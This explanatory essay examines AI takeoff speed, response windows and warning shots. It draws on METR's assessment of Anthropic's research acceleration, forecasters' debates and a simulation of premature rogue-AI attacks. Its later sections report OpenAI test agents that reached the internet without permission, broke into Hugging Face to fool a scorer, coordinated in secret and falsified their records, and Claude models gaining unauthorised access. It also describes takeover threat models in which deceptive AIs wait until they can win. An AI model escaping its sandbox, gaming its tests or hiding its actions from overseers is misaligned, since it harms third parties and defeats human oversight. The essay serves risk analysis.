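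The score alone doesn't show whether the underlying skill jumped. If every task on the test took 20 independent steps, the old model would need to get about 94.6% of steps right to score 33%, and the new one about 99% to score 81%. Mistakes would fall from one in every 18 steps to one in every 95, which is a big improvement but less startling than the change in the final score.

The score rose by 48 points even though Moonshot was trying to hold this skill back. A developer that improves a model's programming may also improve its hacking, because the two share many skills.

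### Measuring acceleration

METR's time horizon is a widely used measure of speed. It is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. By early 2026, time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

The result for a single new model is weak evidence about whether progress has jumped. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, compares two Claude models that Anthropic released two and a half months apart. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours and Opus 4.6 about 12. The old trend of threefold growth a year would have taken the figure to about 6.3 hours, and a faster trend of tenfold a year to about 8. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result was compatible with either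 trend or with an enormous jump.

The interval was so wide because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the models, and METR often had to guess how long a person would take to do them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff.

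They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true multiple near 1.3 or 3.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's analysis of scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

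When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

These differences greatly affect the response window. The table uses the earlier example, in which the danger and defeat thresholds are 15 points apart, progress was originally 15 points a year, and defenders need 3 months to detect a threat and respond.

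| Speed compared with before | Where the figure comes from | Response window | Usable warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | No acceleration | 12 months | 9 months |
| 1.1 | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 10.9 months | 7.9 months |
| 1.4 | All developers | 8.6 months | 5.6 months |
| 1.9 | METR's estimate for Anthropic's index | 6.3 months | 3.3 months |
| 2.9 | Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 4.1 months | 1.1 months |

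These lengths are only illustrations. But the window depends on the most capable system, so if Anthropic is in the lead, its speed matters more than the industry average.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, although other factors probably played a part in late 2025. As a rough illustration, if AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised the speed to about 1.7 times that rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the acceleration.

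People outside Anthropic can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers move faster. METR saw more than it could publish, so its judgement carries more weight than the published figures alone would justify, but readers have to take that judgement on trust.

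The assessment has other limits too:

- The scores cover well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far they reflect broader ability in the real world.
- Models are reaching the top of many of Anthropic's tests, which makes further gains harder to see.
- Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration.
- METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

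Brinsa also compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

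### One jump or a faster trend

A single jump can make average growth look faster. Suppose scores rise by 10 points a year for two years, and by 20 in the third. The developer may have doubled its speed, or it may have kept its old speed and made one discovery worth 10 points. Defenders would want to know which, because scores would rise by another 20 points the following year only if the speed had doubled.

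Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of publicly available models could be read as a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, with no change in speed before or after it. But he argues that this reading no longer holds once METR's data on unreleased models are included. Adding those models raised an earlier estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

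That is good evidence that Mythos was not an isolated jump, though it covers only a year of one company's models. It also shows how far behind outsiders can be, since people who could see only the released models could reasonably argue that nothing had changed except for one step.

### How much work AI does at Anthropic

Anthropic reports increases in automation far larger than a doubling. According to its October 2026 securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and in the third quarter each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

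The amount of code written is a poor measure of progress, because a program can be ten times longer without being more useful. The share of work that Claude leads can exaggerate sudden gains, because a project may go from not counting at all to counting in full when Claude's part of it grows from 40% to 60% in a month. Part of the rise from under 1% to 26% could therefore come from the same effect that makes abilities look emergent.

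Still, large gains in labour are compatible with a mere doubling of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra labour a doubling would take:

1. AI capability grows through better software and more computing power. If each used to supply half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, then software has to improve three times as fast for overall growth to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
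2. Finding better software takes researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips doesn't speed up, research labour has to rise by the square of the increase in software progress, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times.

Anthropic staff informally estimate the increase at about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's answer. The match isn't strong confirmation, because people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and Cotra's answer assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour matters more, a smaller increase would be enough.

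METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement. Anthropic researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life", which suggested such contributions might come soon.

### Work that is harder to score

Later in November METR updated its tests, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also conclude that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

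Some capabilities kept improving exponentially on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Models did less well on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding successful attempts, which is easy for code and mathematics but hard when nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt has succeeded.

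The research group Epoch AI got similar results when it tested models on its own work. It collected tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged models by the standard it expects of people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models Epoch AI tested in November met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%, even though the two scored about the same on Epoch AI's capability index. If the two rounds of marking are comparable, Anthropic's model gained 17 points in about a month and OpenAI's gained none. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first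 attempt and miss the most important findings.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that test scores exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. He compares time horizons predicted from test scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. So a model that the tests suggest can do a 33-hour job could reliably do only a one-hour job at OpenAI. He also finds that the difference is growing.

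This is a serious objection to treating a doubled index score as doubled progress in everything. It applies less to hacking, because a computer can check whether a break-in worked, so developers can train for hacking as they do for programming. A rogue AI might therefore become very good at breaking into systems while its judgement about long plans lagged behind, and such unevenness can lengthen the response window.

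### What an average can hide

A model's overall score can differ from its score for one skill. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 166, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. But it scored 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

An average can completely hide a jump in a dangerous skill. Suppose an index is the simple average of 20 skills and normally rises by 2 points with each new model. It rises by 2 points if every skill improves by 2 points, but also if hacking improves by 40 points and the other 19 skills don't change.

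A smooth average rules out some jumps. If the index has never risen by more than 2 points at once, all 20 skills can't have jumped by 10 points together. If no skill got worse, no single skill can have gained more than 40 points at once. But that limit is too high to rule out a jump across the 15-point gap between the danger and defeat thresholds. If weak hacking were the only thing keeping an AI harmless, and no other weakness limited it afterwards, one model could be below the danger threshold and the next above the defeat threshold while the index stayed exactly on trend.

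## How long forecasters expect the transition to take

Someone who expects AI to improve in small steps can still think the whole transition might take less than a year. Paul Christiano, long the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, now thinks there is a substantial chance of this.

### Christiano's new forecast

In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, Christiano estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover during that year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he gave these figures as a private citizen.

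He had given a similar warning in lectures in Toronto the week before. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with anyone who objects as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He called the risk of this within three years "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as fast as they can. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) also quotes him giving maybe a 20% chance that, within a year, misaligned AI will stop people from living normally. That figure can be higher than his 10% because it includes collateral damage as well as death and enslavement.

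Christiano's main short-term worry is that AI is automating AI development, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of research labour. This does not depend on a capability jump. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano changed his view because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and because METR had found that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

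Superintelligence within a year would probably count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's 2018 definition, which is based on world output, unless the economy took several years to react. But he had already put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. His forecast of when takeoff might start has clearly changed, but his forecast of how long it might last may have changed much less.

*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) outlines the takeover Christiano has in mind. A large group of AI agents working inside a developer gains control of the company and copies itself to outside machines. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and finally overthrow the US government.

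Christiano expects defenders to be slow to notice problems and slow to respond. He thinks developers' risk assessment is probably too immature to show when things are going wrong. If a developer did notice and held its system back, somebody could steal the model or the methods and continue the work. According to Constantin, Christiano thinks better security would take at least months, possibly 6 to 12. So if superintelligence is a year away, developers might need most of that year to make it safe to slow down.

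### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to date particular points along the way:

- **Automated coder:** the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
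- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is better than top human experts at virtually every task, and can do all white-collar work.

No company is likely to fire all its staff to find out whether it has reached one of the first two, so outsiders will have to infer whether it has from evidence such as test scores and staff surveys.

The group became known for Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. It has two endings, one in which developers keep racing and one in which they slow down. When it came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI as capable as people, but their median dates were somewhat later.

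*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the 21 months from the scenario's publication to the start of 2027 would become 32, so the takeoff would start in late 2027. It would last about 18 months instead of 12 and end in mid-2029. The takeoff is both later and longer only because this calculation applies the same slowdown throughout.

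The group's forecasts have moved a lot. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave his median as November 2027, Brendan Halstead's as January 2029 and Eli Lifland's as January 2030. Lifland also put a 10% chance on an automated coder arriving after October 2070.

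One of their simpler calculations shows why the dates are so sensitive to the assumed rate of progress. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The calculation assumes that the extra speed, meaning the speed-up minus 1, doubles every five months. Rising from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. If the extra speed doubles every three and a half months instead, as one reading of Anthropic's staff surveys suggests, the date is November 2027.

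### The acceleration the model missed

The August forecasts failed within three months. Even Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making overall progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. But in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's assessment of Anthropic. *AI 2027* had put that speed-up five months later. Lifland and colleagues list possible reasons why their model was wrong but haven't reached a firm conclusion.

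The forecasters all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. The forecasters used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent pace of progress, with no further speed-up from automation | July or September 2027 |
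| Continue the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the rise in automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in how much each capability-index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the existing model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but their agreement is weaker support than agreement among five independent forecasts would be, because the methods rely heavily on evidence from one company. The February date also comes from simulated futures that the group had considered very unlikely in August. When the group kept only the simulated futures that also matched a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later.

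These forecasts leave little time between the last two milestones. If a superhuman AI researcher has a 70% chance of arriving in 2027, top-expert-dominating AI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of that year, and the second can't come before the first, then the more general AI follows by year-end in 71% of the cases where the researcher arrives in 2027. If the researcher arrived in July, the gap would be less than six months. In a simple model by Tom Davidson, which the group also used, superintelligence is about a year away if AI can keep accelerating its own software progress.

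### Forecasters who expect longer

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is much less convinced that a self-improvement loop will run for long. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, who debates him, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

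Erdil doubts that AI could keep finding much better ways to use a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. AI would have to improve efficiency many times over before the gains ran out, and he doesn't think there is enough evidence to expect that. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is close to full automation and that progress will probably accelerate a lot once it gets there. He expects that acceleration to remove weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data fairly quickly.

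They disagree mainly about whether the explosion will happen, and less about how fast it would be. Erdil describes it as something like ten years of progress in six months, or 20 times the old pace. At that speed, AI in the simple model would cross the one-year gap between D and U in about 18 days. So a forecaster with a median of 2040 can still see a one-in-five chance that, well before then, there will be almost no time to respond. Both agree that their probabilities don't differ hugely and that society needs a plan in either case.

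Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings about Anthropic but came to think people were reading too much into them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that the findings concern the automation of AI research and provide no evidence about the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field. That step may need data from outside AI research, which could be slow to collect. This is a strong objection to using METR's report as evidence for superintelligence in 2027, though it doesn't show that the step will be slow.

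He also suspects that AI labour explains less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR guessed. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, then in one model he uses, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. He thinks it probably did grow faster, because a company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more chips.

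Tadepalli also thinks the staff estimates of AI's help look too high. He calculates that if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up only 40% of the team's staff to avoid going back from the newest models to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, so this estimate leaves out the help researchers were getting before the newer models.

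Even if he is right about the chips, Anthropic is moving just as fast today, so the window for stopping a rogue AI at the current pace does not get longer. But the forecast for next year changes, because a loop that depends on buying more chips is less likely to keep accelerating than one in which AI does most of the work.

*AI Takeoff* (2026), by the LessWrong user ronbodkin, adapts the AI Futures Project's model by adding a separate, slower rate at which AI gets better at telling whether an improvement in test scores will be useful in the real world. If this skill improves at a sixth of the rate of other research judgement, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if it improves at the same rate. Even a severe weakness in this essential skill delays the result by only 20 months in the model, because gains in other skills compound.

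Other forecasters fall between the two sides. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives reasons why the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence might be long. Limits on training data may make it easier to train AI up to the level of human experts than beyond it. An AI may also beat experts by being brilliant at some things while hopeless at others, whereas genius may require getting many skills right.

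### From a date to a response window

A forecast of when AI will automate research doesn't directly show how long defenders would have, because the milestones measure research ability and usefulness to a company rather than D or U.

Even if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in July 2027 and top-expert-dominating AI arrives in January 2028, the time available to stop a rogue AI could vary greatly.

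| AI crosses D | AI crosses U | Window |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027, with the superhuman researcher | October 2027, because many cooperating copies are enough to win | 3 months |
| January 2027, through skill at hacking | January 2028, with AI that beats experts at everything | 12 months |
| January 2027, through skill at hacking | January 2029, because it first needs robots and factories | 24 months |

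Mowshowitz separates several dates that people often confuse, including when AI takes over AI research, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and when AI is visibly in charge. The second date is the closest to U, and people might pass it without noticing. He thinks it is possible but unlikely that this date will fall in 2027, though he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at not far below 50%.

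Christiano comes closer to forecasting U when he discusses AI that could overthrow the government. He thinks it is urgent to find out whether such AI is three, six or twelve months away. If AI were already at D, and detection and response together took three months, defenders would have no usable time in the first case, three months in the second and nine in the third.

The date when takeoff starts is also a poor guide to how long it will last. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, later than the AI Futures Project does. But he thinks automated research would compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year. That progress took about six years, so progress would be about six times as fast.

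Progress this fast would leave defenders little time even if it began much later. Suppose the best AI is at 40 at the end of 2026 and improves by only 2 points a year, reaching the danger threshold of 60 at the end of 2036. Developers then automate AI research, and progress rises to 90 points a year, six times the 15 points a year used earlier. AI crosses the 15-point gap in 2 months, so defenders who need 3 months are too late, even though they had ten years to prepare.

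An early start can give defenders much more time. Suppose AI reaches 60 in March 2027 because it has become very good at programming and hacking. Suppose also that, as Tadepalli thinks possible, fixing its remaining weaknesses requires data that developers can collect only slowly, so progress falls to 5 points a year. The window then lasts three years, until March 2030, and defenders with the same 3-month delay have 33 usable months.

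## Whether weaker rogue systems give warning first

A response window is only useful if defenders know it has opened. On the most hopeful view, a weaker AI will give them a warning shot by trying something harmful and failing. People who argue this assume that capability rises without a large jump, so several systems fall between D and U. They expect some of those systems to have bad goals and some to overestimate their chances.

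A warning is much more likely when capabilities grow in small steps. Suppose the gap is 15 points wide, as before, and each system inside it has a 40% chance of doing something harmful that people notice. With steps of 5 points, three systems fall in the gap. If they behave independently, the chance of at least one warning is 78%. With steps of 30 points, there is a 50% chance that no system falls in the gap, so the chance of a warning drops to 20%.

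### Whether similar systems would all stay quiet

In the days of GPT-3, the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Daniel Kokotajlo debated warning shots online with Evan Hubinger. Hubinger expected no warning shot for deception by default. He thought advanced AI systems would mostly be aligned or misaligned together, because developers copy existing systems, adapt many products from one general model and use current AI to help build new systems. If the first advanced system was deceptive and its developers missed this in training, the systems around it would probably share its goals.

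An AI that isn't sure it can win might still try if its developers are about to replace it with a system that has different goals. But if the replacement has the same goals, the AI loses little by waiting. Hubinger thought systems with the same goals could all wait until they were ready to act together, and that by then people probably couldn't undo the result.

Shah replied that this story assumes a jump without saying so, in which the AI systems as a group go from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a coordinated takeover. He thought the usual arguments against jumps apply to groups as well as to single systems. He agreed that a jump would mean fewer warnings, but denied that similar alignment would cause one. He also doubted that the systems would be so similar, because developers give them further training for very different jobs.

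He listed five ways a warning could come about:

- An AI too incompetent to count as either aligned or misaligned does something bad, and it is clear that a more capable version would deceive people.
- A misaligned AI tries a deceptive plan, and people catch it.
- Developers are about to replace a misaligned AI, so it tries a plan that it knows will probably fail.
- A person demonstrates convincingly that an AI is misaligned.
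- Another AI demonstrates it.

Shah thought similar alignment among AIs would only make it less likely that one AI exposes another. Hubinger thought it would also make failed plans rarer, because a coordinated attempt is harder to bungle. He added that an AI would no longer have a reason to gamble on acting before it is replaced, since its replacement would be similarly aligned.

The 40% example suggests that Hubinger is partly right. If the three systems in the gap share tendencies, so that all of them visibly misbehave or none does, the chance of a warning is 40% instead of 78%, even though capability hasn't jumped. That is still twice as high as the chance with 30-point steps. Shared tendencies can also help defenders, because a flaw that makes one system reckless would make the others reckless too.

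Kokotajlo defended Hubinger's conclusion without relying on similarity. He distinguished between the abilities to take over the world, to deceive people, and to judge whether a takeover would work. All three might improve gradually, but if AI systems become good at deceiving and at judging their chances before they are able to take over, none will try until it is likely to succeed. He compared this to a mutinous crew that keeps quiet until it can overpower the captain.

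In the simple model, suppose AI gets good at hiding and at judging its chances when it reaches 65. If it gains 15 points a year, warnings could come during the first 4 months of a 12-month window. The other 8 months would be quiet, and defenders might take that as a sign that the problem had gone away.

Shah accepted that the first takeover attempt might succeed, but he didn't think this was especially relevant. He expected AI systems to deceive people about smaller things first, and gave numerical estimates of this. The estimates assume that there is no discontinuity, and that nobody has solved the problem in practice by the time AI systems capable of that much damage are doing a lot of the world's work.

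| Kind of warning | Example | Shah's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with some real damage | An AI assistant falsely claims that it can't use a scheduling tool | 95% |
| Moderate, comparable to a crime | An AI that runs a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major, and huge news | An AI blows up a building after hiding the plan from its own users | 60% |
| Failed takeover | An AI tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

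Kokotajlo also expected minor warnings, but he thought they would make companies and governments only moderately more careful, while Shah expected a major increase in caution. Hubinger and Shah also defined warnings differently. Hubinger counted only cases in which a deployed model causes obvious real-world harm, while Shah would also count behaviour that developers catch in training, as long as it could bring experts to a consensus.

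### Attacks that come too early

A simple simulation supports the view that some AI will attack too soon. It illustrates the "Leeroy Jenkins principle", named after a video-game player who charges into a fight while his team is still planning.

The simulation has 1,000 AI systems that all secretly want to defeat humanity. Each one estimates how many years of preparation it needs for a good chance of winning, say 80%, and attacks when that time is up. The estimates average 10 years, which is the right answer, with a standard deviation of 2 years, so about two thirds of the systems guess between 8 and 12.

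The timing of the first attack depends on the most overconfident system. In repeated runs, the first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years and never comes close to 10 years. With only 10 systems, the most likely time is about 7.5 years. With three, the chance that none attacks early is one in eight, because each system is as likely to guess too high as too low.

Another version of the simulation releases the systems over five years. Later systems are more capable, so the preparation they need falls from 10 years to 1, and their estimates get more accurate. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack comes after 1.7 years and is 7.6 years premature. The systems with the least accurate estimates can attack earliest because developers build them first.

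These results depend on the systems making independent mistakes. A thousand copies of one model might all make the same estimate and so behave like a single system with an even chance of waiting long enough. Ten different models with 100 copies each would behave more like the group of 10. So Hubinger's point about similar systems weakens this argument too.

Some systems might also refuse to attack until they were almost certain to win, but a single less careful system could still provide a warning. A more serious problem is that a feeble attack could make people think rogue AI is harmless. If there were many rogue systems, stronger attacks would soon correct that impression, but people would need time to learn from them. In the version with 1,000 systems, the first attack comes about six years before a typical system is ready. If everything happened ten times as fast, the gap would be about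 seven months.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking skills on a test called ExploitGym. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards and meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Most of the agents that broke in ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

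*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Two of the researchers work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The agents had set up an improvised message board inside one of OpenAI's internal systems.

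Published figures for the number of agents vary because they count different things.

| Number of agents | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | Agents that OpenAI launched in the ExploitGym experiments |
| About 1,200 | Agents that used the main message board between 8 and 13 July |
| About 700 | Agents on the board that took part in the attack on Hugging Face |
| 533 | Agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% of which quickly joined in |

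Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents collaborated on the board. The figure of 1,200 is better supported because it comes from the board's own records, but it leaves out agents that used only other boards or were active outside those dates.

According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents ran commands on 41 of the server programs that process Hugging Face's datasets, took complete control of at least one machine and gained administrator-level access to wider parts of its network. At one point, their access spread from a single server program to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of private data. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

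This is direct evidence that AI systems can cause harm while people are still able to stop them. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, and OpenAI shut down the experimental model later that month. On Shah's scale, the attack was at least a moderate warning, since breaking into a company's computers is a crime. It fits Hubinger's definition less well because the harm, though real, came from models in testing and not from a deployed product.

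### Why the agents attacked

The agents were trying to pass their tests. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents had already worked out the expected answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had found the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer so that they could fool it.

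OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted their answers days earlier, and the break-in did not raise their scores. These systems could break into a well-known company, yet they had misunderstood a basic fact about their own situation. The Leeroy Jenkins principle relies on this kind of mistake. Hundreds of the agents acted on the same mistake, so their errors were not independent.

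The agents pursued aims that OpenAI had not approved, and they found a new route to the internet after OpenAI had closed an earlier one, but they did these things to get a passing score. Nothing in the incident suggests that they were trying to take over OpenAI or the world. We can therefore learn little from it about how an AI that wanted power would behave, and such an AI might wait before acting. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI not to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

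The incident supports Hubinger's claim that similar AI systems can coordinate. OpenAI hadn't set these agents up to work together, yet some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group. One agent handed out about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents running on two different models took part, so coordination didn't require identical systems.

Shah hoped that one AI might expose another, but that did not happen here. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on.

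Their coordination was also clumsy. Agents interfered with one another's work, and in early July an earlier group had generated so much activity that it crashed the messaging system it was using. Such a group may be more powerful than a single agent but also much easier to notice.

At least 20% of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined showed a clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7% falsified small parts of them. The falsifications the researchers found were obvious tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out having missed better ones. Whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer. An agent that used the same skills to deceive human investigators would be harder to catch, so the next incident may not leave records this clear.

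### How long OpenAI took to notice

OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble before they understood what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next | Days until containment began on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was | 55 |
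| 27 June | A security alert led back to agents taking the hacking test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test | 23 |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal system | OpenAI took the system offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July | 15 |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of credentials | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests | 1 |

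The attack on Hugging Face happened between the last two alerts. Hugging Face announced a security breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI linked the breach to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI took nearly all of the 55 days to recognise the problem. After the 19 July alert, it put its first containment measures in place in about a day. It stopped all training and use of the experimental model by 25 July, then found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signs could have led to a quicker response.

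A delay of 55 days is shorter than the three months allowed for detection and response in the earlier examples. At 15 points a year, AI would gain about 2 points in that time. But at 90 points a year, the pace in the automated research example, it would gain nearly 14, almost the whole gap between D and U. This was also a fairly easy case, because most of the agents' activity ran through computers that OpenAI controlled and could switch off.

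Other developers have been slower to notice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In each case Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake in the set-up had left it online. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three of the cases. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering records to share with METR.

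That delay of roughly seven months is longer than the 6.3-month window in the example based on METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious, which is some reassurance that few such incidents went unnoticed.

There had also been smaller warnings. According to The Decoder, METR published a report in May on 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some escaped from test environments, and some tried to cover their tracks. Shah was right that lesser incidents would come first. But they didn't make OpenAI careful enough to stop its test on 27 June, which fits Kokotajlo's expectation that minor warnings bring only a moderate response.

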